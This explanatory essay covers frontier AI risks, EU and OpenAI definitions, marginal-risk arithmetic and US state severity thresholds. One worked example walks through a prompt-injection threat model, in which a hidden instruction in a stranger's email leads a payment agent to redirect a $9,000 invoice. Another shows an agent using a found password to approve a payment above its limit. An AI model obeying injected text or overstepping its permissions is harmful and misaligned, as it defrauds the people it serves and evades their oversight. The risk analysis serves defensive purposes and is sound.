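# Frontier AI Risks: What Sets Them Apart and How They Are Identified Before Release

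## What is a frontier AI system, and what is meant by its risks?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time, and a frontier AI system is the product a company builds around such a model. A frontier risk is a risk of severe harm that the most capable models create or significantly increase. Two standard examples are a model helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and a model escaping its operators' control. Researchers and governments settled on most of this vocabulary in 2023, and it now shapes how developers test their models before release.

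A general-purpose model can write letters, debug code and answer questions about chemistry, all with the same set of weights (the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output), whereas a narrow model does one job, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers make general-purpose models. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and rewards the outputs that people prefer. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars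 to develop. Much of this subject concerns testing because nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so the developer has to find out afterwards what the model can do.

Sources disagree about which AI systems are general-purpose. In a discussion paper for its 2023 AI summit, the UK government excluded AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the image generator DALL·E 3, because neither could perform a wide enough variety of tasks. Bengio and colleagues count DALL·E 3 and the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. They reason that researchers can adapt a protein model to other work, such as predicting how proteins interact.

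### A label that moves

"Frontier" is a relative term, so the systems it covers change as newer ones overtake them. In 2023 the UK government meant the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, and its summary of talks at the summit described the latest frontier systems as "GPT4 and equivalents". Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence up to December 2025, include GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among their examples of language systems, and newer models have since overtaken those. GPT-4 didn't lose any abilities when other models passed it, so it could in principle still assist with any harm it could have assisted with in 2023.

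In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave two reasons for tying safety work to the frontier. More capable models succeed at more tasks, including harmful ones, and researchers understand a novel model less well than a familiar one. Their definition covers both capability and novelty. A frontier model is close to or above the average capability of the best existing models, and it also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. They called the definition loose and conceded that computing "average capabilities" requires many judgment calls about which tests to count and how to weight them.

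Another reason to focus on the frontier is that abilities spread quickly, and a dangerous one can be caught there early, while only a few companies have it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of this spread. Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. In March, a Stanford group used LLaMA in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. Other developers commonly matched or improved on a newly announced result within one or two years.

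### The model and the system around it

A model by itself takes an input and returns an output. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications.

Suppose a small building firm subscribes to an AI agent to answer suppliers, book deliveries and pay invoices. An agent is a system that works toward a goal over many steps with little supervision. This one is built on a general-purpose model. The vendor has added scaffolding, which is software that feeds emails to the model, stores notes and uses the model's text to send messages or make bank transfers. The firm's owner has granted the agent permissions for the inbox, calendar and bank account. The system also has a safeguard, meaning a measure that lowers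 the risk from a given ability. This safeguard requires the owner to approve any payment above $10,000.

The same model in a plain chat window can explain how a bank transfer works but cannot make one. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools she has. Users and other companies keep adding tools and finding better prompts after release, so the abilities of the whole system can jump even if the underlying model barely changes. Many developers also let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on the customers' own data. A test of the bare model before release can miss the effects of these changes.

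### From hazard to risk

Harm is damage that somebody actually suffers, such as the building firm's loss of $9,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. For the building firm, one hazard is an email from a stranger. Anderljung and colleagues describe how such an email can be used to attack an AI assistant. In this attack, called prompt injection, the text looks innocent to the human reader but contains wording that the model treats as an instruction, for example to send the user's data to the attacker.

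A threat model joins the hazard to the harm. It is a description of who or what could cause the harm, by which steps, and what the AI system contributes to each. For the building firm it might run like this:

1. A fraudster finds out which timber supplier the firm uses.
2. He emails the firm, with a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details.
3. The agent reads the email and changes the details in the firm's records.
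4. At the end of the month the agent pays the supplier's $9,000 invoice into the fraudster's account. The sum is below the approval limit, so the owner sees nothing.
5. Nobody compares the account numbers until the supplier complains.

The agent plays no part in step 1 and carries out steps 3 and 4 by itself. Separating the steps lets a tester measure how often the agent obeys such an email, and lets the owner see several points where the sequence could be stopped. A human clerk might have fallen for the same email, so the risk with the AI system can be compared with the risk without it. The difference is the marginal risk.

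Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Suppose the $9,000 fraud has a 1 in 500 chance of succeeding in any year. The expected loss is $9,000 / 500 = $18 a year. A 1 in 5 million chance of losing $90 million has the same expected loss, but a sensible owner would treat it differently because the firm would not survive it. Frontier risks resemble the $90 million case. They may be improbable and may have no precedent, and their expected loss doesn't show how severe the harm would be.

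Three more terms describe where a risk comes from. *Capability* is what a model is able to do, such as operate a payment page or write a letter in the supplier's style. *Propensity* is what it tends to do, such as obey an instruction in a stranger's email or stop to ask the owner. *Affordance* is what its surroundings let it do, which here means using the bank account. The fraud needs all three, because it would fail if the model could not operate the payment page, always asked the owner first, or had no access to the account.

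Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing separately whether a model could cause extreme harm (its capability) and whether it was inclined to (its propensity). As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its own propensities are bad. This cautious rule depends mostly on capability. The European Union's later Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to examine propensities and affordances as well, according to a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

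### Three routes to harm

The simplest route to harm is misuse, where someone deliberately uses the system to do harm. A fraudster could subscribe to the same agent the building firm uses and have it write to ten thousand firms, posing each time as a supplier the firm knows. Severe cases include attacks on critical infrastructure and help with biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

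An AI system can take unauthorized action without anyone intending harm. Suppose the owner tells the agent to get an urgent delivery paid for by noon, and the invoice is for $12,000, which is above the agent's spending limit. The agent finds the owner's password in an old email, logs in and approves the payment. The tendency behind such actions, which researchers call misalignment, is to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. By contrast, an agent that misreads $900 as $9,000 has made an error but has not overstepped its authority. Bengio and colleagues class both kinds of failure as "malfunctions", while Shevlane and colleagues leave out incompetence because they consider existing tests of accuracy and robustness already suited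 to it.

Wider effects on society are harder to attribute to any one system. If thousands of firms handed their bookkeeping to AI agents, for example, trainee bookkeepers might find no work and owners might stop checking the accounts. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence up to the end of 2025 and found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Tests of a model reveal little about these harms because they depend so much on what people and institutions do with it, so Shevlane and colleagues excluded them. Bengio and colleagues call these effects "systemic risks", but in the EU's AI Act that term means risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which can include misuse and loss of control.

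The routes can cross. In the email fraud a person intends the theft, and the agent does something that its owner never authorized.

### Where the idea came from

Staff of the leading AI companies helped write both of the 2023 papers that gave the field its terms. Shevlane and colleagues, who wrote the May paper, came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as well as universities and research institutes. Developers already tested their models for bias, toxic language and recitation of copyrighted text. Shevlane and colleagues proposed extending such testing to harm on an extreme scale, and using the results to decide whether to train a model, whether to release it, and how tightly to guard its weights.

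In July, Anderljung and colleagues (with co-authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft) made the case for regulation. They defined frontier models by danger more than by rank, as highly capable general models that *could* have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, since they wanted duties to apply before anyone had shown a given model to be dangerous. Their argument rested on three problems:

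- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, had seemed to appear suddenly. (The authors acknowledged that other researchers disputed this.)
- **Deployment safety.** Users keep finding ways around a model's refusals, and the same skill can serve good and bad ends.
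- **Proliferation.** Models leak, developers publish them, and competitors reproduce them.

If this is right, rules for particular sectors such as policing or power supply will miss part of the danger, because a general model can reach customers that no sector regulator oversees. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted oversight from development onward. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise to use in regulation.

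On 4 September 2023, the UK government announced that its coming AI Safety Summit would focus on "risks created or significantly exacerbated by the most powerful AI systems". In its scope paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government instead described a small set of potential harms "most likely to be realised at the frontier", and added that a few very specific narrow systems might cause them too. The scope paper's condition is weaker because it concerns where a harm will probably occur, whereas the announcement's wording requires that the powerful system cause the risk or make it much worse.

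The government chose two kinds of risk for the summit, misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other forums. This drew complaints before the summit opened, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls to extend the scope beyond frontier AI. About 100 participants were due to meet at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. According to the summary of their discussion of misuse, the models of the day made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated bad actors.

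At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made their own commitments. AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. If a company could not bring a risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments were voluntary, and the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". The signatories also widened the definition of frontier AI from "models" to "models or systems", which adds the tools and permissions around a model. According to the UK government, 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds.

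Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The European Union's AI Act binds providers of the most advanced models, who can show compliance by following the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary. In the United States, California and New York have passed laws that place duties on developers of frontier models.

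## What separates a frontier risk from AI harms in general?

A frontier risk has to be severe, and it has to come from something that only the most capable models can do, or that they do much better than anything else. Many AI harms meet only one of these conditions. Software that ranks job applicants can discriminate against thousands of people, but it can be simple software rather than a frontier model. A frontier model that invents a restaurant's opening hours causes only a wasted trip. Harder cases need a more exact test. The EU AI Act's legal definition of systemic risk and the five criteria OpenAI uses to choose which capabilities it tracks are both detailed enough to apply clause by clause.

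### The European Union's legal test

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, sets three conditions for a systemic risk in point 65.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Point 64 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models, so the bar rises as those models improve. If people can cause a harm just as well with a small, old model, the harm isn't specific to the frontier, however bad it is. Taken literally, the legal definition oddly stops covering an older model's help with a weapon once newer models overtake it, even though the help is as useful as before.

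The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU's market. Wide reach can be enough, as can actual or "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. "Foreseeable" includes harms that nobody has suffered yet. The article sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses, and because it lists fundamental rights alongside safety, it can also cover harms such as discrimination.

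Finally, the effects must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer, through the firms that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. For example, if the model behind the building firm's payment agent follows instructions hidden in emails, every assistant that other vendors build on that model may have the same weakness, and the same trick could work on all their customers.

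The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the 2025 Code of Practice for the most advanced models, turns the article into a procedure. It treats the three conditions as essential and adds six "contributing" characteristics for providers to consider: the risk grows with capability, it grows with reach, it materializes quickly, it sets off other risks, it is hard to reverse, or a few people can cause a disproportionate amount of harm. A provider compiles a list of harms its model might cause, analyzes them in this light, and keeps the ones that are systemic. The examples for the starting list are broad, and include major accidents, discrimination, public mental health and sexual images of people who never consented to them. Four risks bypass this sorting, and every signatory has to assess them:

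- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

The independent experts who chaired the drafting see the core of the legal definition as the requirement that a risk be specific to frontier capabilities. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

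### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a narrower job than the EU definition. It determines which capabilities the company measures before each major release, and for which it prepares safeguards in advance. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
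2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm, which OpenAI sets at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome as described with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI.
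5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The criterion of being net new applies to an outcome "as described", and OpenAI explains that the description includes the outcome's scale, who causes it and what it costs. A person with only basic technical training making a biological weapon would therefore be net new, even though governments could make such weapons long before 2021. By the same reasoning, almost any harm that AI makes much cheaper is net new, so the severity criterion has to exclude most everyday harms.

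Measurability is an odd criterion because it depends on the state of testing, not on the danger. Although a nuclear weapon would clearly cause severe harm, OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological capabilities in a "Research Category", a second list for capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. OpenAI says this is because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and because there are physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. The list also includes autonomous replication, in which a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources without human help. A company that tracked only what it could measure would have a reason to neglect the dangers it understood least, and the second list partly addresses that problem.

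Three Tracked Categories remain: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research, including research on the system itself). OpenAI removed persuasion, saying that it didn't fit the criteria and that many of its problems need society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision split safety experts, some of whom praised the clearer risk categories.

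OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI's reason was that its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, and much of the document dates back to 2023. On 1 September, the company was still using the framework to classify its new model, Astra.

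### Marginal risk as a calculation

Both tests compare a world with the model to a world without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gave this comparison its usual form. The paper objected that studies of the dangers of models with downloadable weights often showed what a model could do without comparing that with what people could already do using a search engine. In its framework, the analyst starts by identifying a specific threat and the risk and defenses that exist without the model. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, called marginal risk, assesses how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, the paper concluded that the research of the time was too thin to establish the marginal risk.

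For a single harm, the calculation is

marginal risk = (probability with the model − probability without it) × severity

and an analyst who cares about several harms does this for each of them. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Ten groups a year try to release a dangerous pathogen, and each success kills 10,000 people. Without the model an attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, and with it 1% of the time.

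- Without the model: 10 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year
- With the model: 10 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year
- Marginal risk: 1,000 − 100 = 900 expected deaths a year

These averages don't describe a typical year. If ten independent attempts are made in a year and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 9.6%, so in roughly nine years out of ten nobody dies. A decade without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the model was safe.

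The illustration changes only the success rate, but a model could also change the number of attempts or the deaths per success. If easier methods tempted twenty groups instead of ten, expected deaths with the model would be 2,000 and the marginal risk would be 1,900. The two threshold levels in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) correspond loosely to these factors. A "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones. In biology, the High level covers helping novices make known agents, which raises the frequency and likelihood of attacks. The Critical level includes helping experts develop new agents, which could raise the number of deaths per attack.

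Safeguards also affect marginal risk. If refusals and monitoring blocked 90% of the model's added help, the success rate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.19%, for 190 expected deaths and a marginal risk of 90. The same model can therefore have two marginal risks, one without safeguards and one for the product as customers receive it. A developer who quotes the smaller figure is relying on the safeguards to work.

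Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, and the thresholds don't supply them. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that this might mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or all of them, a 10,000-fold difference. I find it hard to see how anyone could use the threshold in the calculation without first establishing which OpenAI means.

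### The dispute over the baseline

The hardest part of the calculation is choosing what "without the model" means. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document for meeting Californian and EU law, keeps that baseline. But OpenAI isn't consistent across subjects. The Preparedness Framework measures self-improvement against the work of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024, and its cybersecurity threshold refers to "existing bottlenecks" without giving a year.

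The alternative is to compare each new model with whatever people can use on the day of its release, including rivals' products and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). This has an obvious appeal, because an attacker who can't use the new model will use one of those. Its weakness appears over a series of releases. Suppose the success rate in the pathogen example reaches 1% in five equal steps:

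| Model released | Success rate | Expected deaths a year | Added since the previous model | Added since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (tools of 2021) | 0.10% | 100 | – | – |
| Model 1 | 0.28% | 280 | 180 | 180 |
| Model 2 | 0.46% | 460 | 180 | 360 |
| Model 3 | 0.64% | 640 | 180 | 540 |
| Model 4 | 0.82% | 820 | 180 | 720 |
| Model 5 | 1.00% | 1,000 | 180 | 900 |

If every developer accepts a marginal risk below 200 expected deaths a year and compares its model with the previous one, all five models pass, even though expected deaths rise tenfold. If developers instead compare their models with the fixed 2021 baseline, Model 2 already fails.

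Defenders of the moving baseline can fairly reply that once Model 5 is free to download, a sixth developer prevents almost no deaths by withholding an equally capable model. Withholding it also deprives people of its benefits, which in biology might include new treatments. Under a fixed baseline, the sixth model would still count as adding 900 expected deaths a year, however many equivalent models were already available. That figure describes how much more dangerous the world has become since 2021, but it is a poor guide to what withholding one more model would achieve.

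However, the reply depends on the alternatives being real. An open-weight model may need expensive hardware and some skill to run, whereas a popular chatbot offers the same help to millions of people and might increase the number of attempts. A company can also withdraw a model it hosts after clear misuse, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a rival's hosted model is a weaker excuse than an open-weight one.

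Calculating the marginal risk of one company's release can also miss harm that companies could prevent together, because the calculation takes other companies' decisions as given. If two companies have each finished a model that would raise the success rate to 1%, and each expects the other to release, each can correctly conclude that holding back alone would save nobody. Both then release, although holding back together would have prevented 900 expected deaths a year.

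OpenAI uses both baselines, at different stages. It compares a model's biological capabilities with the tools available in 2021 to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. When it then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, its advisers also consider the risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same threshold. This seems sensible, because a model's assessed danger doesn't fall whenever a rival catches up. But the current state of the market can still weaken the protection that customers get.

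### When a rival releases first

The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in a capability area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

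In the pathogen example, a rival's unprotected model has already brought expected deaths to 1,000 a year. Relaxing the safeguards on an equally capable OpenAI model would then add little risk, because an attacker can already use the rival's. OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". That limits how far its safeguards could fall, but only relative to the rival's, so the least careful developer determines the minimum for everyone with a similar rule. The section also has no provision for restoring the old safeguards if the rival withdraws its model.

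*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* harshly criticizes other parts of the framework but is more favorable to this section. It expresses doubt that OpenAI will remain more protective than its rivals, but calls a promise to announce the change and share evidence better than no promise. The section might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Still, the critique questions whether the framework is strong enough to constrain the company.

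The EU's Code of Practice uses different baselines for different duties. For security against theft, the baseline is the current market, so a provider is exempt if its model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Protecting a model's weights from theft has little benefit when better ones are freely available.

The Code is stricter about risk assessment. A provider can skip some work, such as outside testing, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, within a negligible margin, and must not create a materially different route to harm. Minor gains in capability don't count against it if they don't materially increase the risk. The provider also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which it will usually have only for its own models or for open ones.

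The Code limits which models can serve as a reference, so the standard isn't simply a moving baseline. A reference model must have gone through a full assessment with an acceptable result, unless it was on the market before the Code came out, and there must be no other reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable. A rival's reckless release therefore doesn't lower the standard. The full-assessment requirement also makes it harder to build a chain of models, each cleared by comparison with the last, like the five in the table. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

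### Five cases

OpenAI has itself classified two of the cases below, by tracking biological and cyber capabilities. It says it studies bias and emotional well-being outside the framework. The remaining entries are based on the wording of the two tests, and several are debatable.

| Case | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | Systemic under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
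| Biased hiring software | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Doubtful |
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Doubtful |
| Helping a novice make a biological weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated discovery of software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Partly | No | Possible |

Bias in hiring is easy to measure, for instance by submitting identical applications under different names and comparing the scores. It fails OpenAI's test on novelty, because employers discriminated long before 2021, and on severity, because even widespread discrimination does not amount to a single catastrophe on OpenAI's scale. It comes closer to qualifying under EU law, because the Code lists discrimination as an example and a biased general-purpose model could pass its bias to every hiring product that vendors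 build on it. But it falls short on specificity, since a crude ranking program can be just as biased as a frontier model.

A sexual deepfake is a fabricated sexual image or video of a real person. Face-swapping programs existed in 2021, but a convincing fake now takes less skill and money, and OpenAI's wording about cost arguably makes the cheaper version net new. The harm is often irremediable because victims can't recall images that strangers have copied. Sexual deepfakes therefore fall outside OpenAI's frontier risks only because they don't meet its standard for severity. The Code mentions such images, but people can also make them with older image generators, which again raises the problem of specificity. Being listed as an example doesn't settle whether they qualify, because the Code directs providers who are in doubt about its list back to the probability and severity of the harm and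 to the legal definition.

Help with a biological weapon easily passes both tests. OpenAI can trace the path to harm through five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and checks whether a model provides sensitive information at each. The EU definition of the risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, which is similar to OpenAI's concern about novices.

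Finding software flaws is a less clear case than the row of yeses suggests. Human experts were already finding flaws in 2021, so the new elements are speed, scale and the absence of a person. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing the individual steps. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws before criminals reach them. The marginal risk could therefore be negative if defenders got access first and made repairs quickly, but strongly positive if attackers got access first. A capability test alone can't determine which will happen.

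Emotional dependence builds up over months and varies from person to person, so it is hard to test for before release. The harm is not immediate, and it is not clearly beyond remedy because a company can change a chatbot that encourages dependence. It therefore fails OpenAI's last criterion, even if the total harm across millions of users is large. EU law treats speed and irreversibility as contributing characteristics, not requirements. The Code includes public mental health among its examples, and a model's reach can establish the impact. A provider would still have to decide whether the dependence came from frontier capabilities or from the product's design.

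The tests also give different results for two risks that are clearly not everyday harms. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control, whereas OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks only self-improvement and keeps autonomous replication on its research list until the threat models mature. OpenAI dropped persuasion from that framework but brought it back in its 2026 governance document as "harmful manipulation" because the Code requires it. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory, sets no capability tiers for it, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

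## How much harm, and of what kind, makes a risk a frontier risk?

Laws in three US states set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. California came first, in September 2025, with the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The Act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release, will "materially contribute" to harm on that scale.

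New York's definition is the same because Governor Kathy Hochul responded to a bill from the state legislature with a near-verbatim copy of California's, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported. Legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in, but the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps California's definition and exclusions. It became law on 27 March 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, whose definition Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

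OpenAI works with two severity lines of its own, one in its Preparedness Framework and one in its Frontier Governance Framework.

| Text | People | Money | Single incident? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not required | The four other criteria for a Tracked Category |
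| California, SB 53 | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | More than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property | Required | One of three kinds of model conduct; several exclusions |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As California | As California | Required | As California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Virtually identical to California | Virtually identical to California | Virtually identical to California |
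| Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) | More than 50 fatalities | $1 billion of property damage or losses | Required | Given as an example of severe harm |
| EU AI Act | No figure | No figure | Not required | The legal test for systemic risk |

Summaries of the state laws often leave out injuries. California's statute counts deaths and injuries together, so on the natural reading, an attack that killed 20 people and badly injured 40 would meet its threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, begins with a reference to "more than 50 deaths" and gives the full definition only further down. OpenAI also mentions only deaths in its governance framework, but it states there that the framework covers catastrophic risks as California defines them, so the omission probably doesn't change what the company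 has to assess.

The statute's opening findings include no reason for choosing the number 50. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Halving the number widened the definition at a time when most other amendments were narrowing the bill.

### What the state laws count

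Fifty casualties are not enough by themselves. The harm has to arise from an incident in which the model does one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts with no meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
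3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight narrows the second item. Suppose a gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a bank and causes a $2 billion loss. Read literally, the second item excludes this attack because the gang closely supervised the model, but it would include an attack with the same loss if the gang had only given the model a target and left it to work unsupervised overnight.

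The statute also excludes information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A textbook or a website counts as such a source, but a rival company's chatbot does not. The legal baseline is therefore closer to OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021 than to what is on the market today, and a developer can't escape the definition by showing that other frontier models already provide the same information.

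The exclusion clearly applies when a model repeats an encyclopedia's account of how a nerve agent affects the body, and clearly does not apply when a model works out from a novice's laboratory notes why his last attempt failed, which no encyclopedia can do. It is harder to apply when a model assembles a plan from forty published papers. Every fact in the plan is public, but nobody has published the plan itself, and the statute leaves open whether the facts or the plan must be "substantially similar" to public information.

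The statute also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and falls in share prices. The exclusion for share prices can decide whether a cyberattack counts. If an attack destroys $400 million of equipment and data and the victim's shares then lose $3 billion in value, only the $400 million counts, which is well below the threshold. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the exclusions for public information, federal activity and share prices were among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

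Large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and what they do about the results. According to the committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standard for these disclosures. The $1 billion and 50-person figures therefore determine which risks a company must write about. Crossing either line doesn't make a model illegal, and the company still decides how much of such a risk it will accept.

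The threshold for reporting is much lower. Under California's law, a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. It also includes cases without injury in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report such incidents in California and 72 hours in New York.

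### Why OpenAI has two definitions

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion, the severity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is about 40 times higher in people and 200 times higher in money than the one in its governance framework. The money figures also measure different things. Economic damage can include lost business across a whole economy, whereas the state laws count damage to or loss of property.

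OpenAI says the documents serve different purposes. The governance framework is meant to meet baseline legal requirements, so its figures come from the law. The Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, and OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that these get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". It also says its safety measures address many harms below the bar. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, because a team that had to treat a $1 billion fraud and a pandemic as the same class of event might spend too much of its time on the fraud, which is more likely and easier to study.

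The legal line for harm is two orders of magnitude lower, but capability thresholds have mostly not fallen with it, even though a model needs less ability to contribute to 51 deaths than to several thousand. In biology, the second of three tiers in the governance framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold almost word for word, and the third tier does the same with the Critical threshold. The cybersecurity tiers are also close to their counterparts.

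One possible reason is that biological harm is hard to sort by size. A person who can make and release a dangerous pathogen might kill ten people or ten thousand, depending on the agent and on luck, and testers can't tell from the model which would happen. That reason is weaker for cyberattacks, where causing $1 billion of damage may take far less skill than causing $200 billion. It would be useful to know whether OpenAI derived its tiers for cyberattacks from the legal figures or carried them over from the older document.

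### Many small harms

The state laws' single-incident condition excludes harm that is large only in total. Suppose a model gives expert-level help to 60 unrelated poisoners, each of whom makes a chemical weapon and kills four people. The model has contributed to 240 deaths through the kind of assistance the laws name, but these deaths don't meet the definition because no single incident caused more than 50 casualties. In practice, a model with this ability would probably also create a foreseeable risk of one larger attack, and the developer would have to assess it for that reason.

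Because of the single-incident condition, a risk can fall outside the state definition and still meet OpenAI's severity criterion, even though OpenAI's figure is nominally 40 times higher. For example, 1,000 such poisoners would cause 4,000 deaths in total. That is enough for the Preparedness Framework, which has no single-incident condition, but the deaths would still fall outside the state definition.

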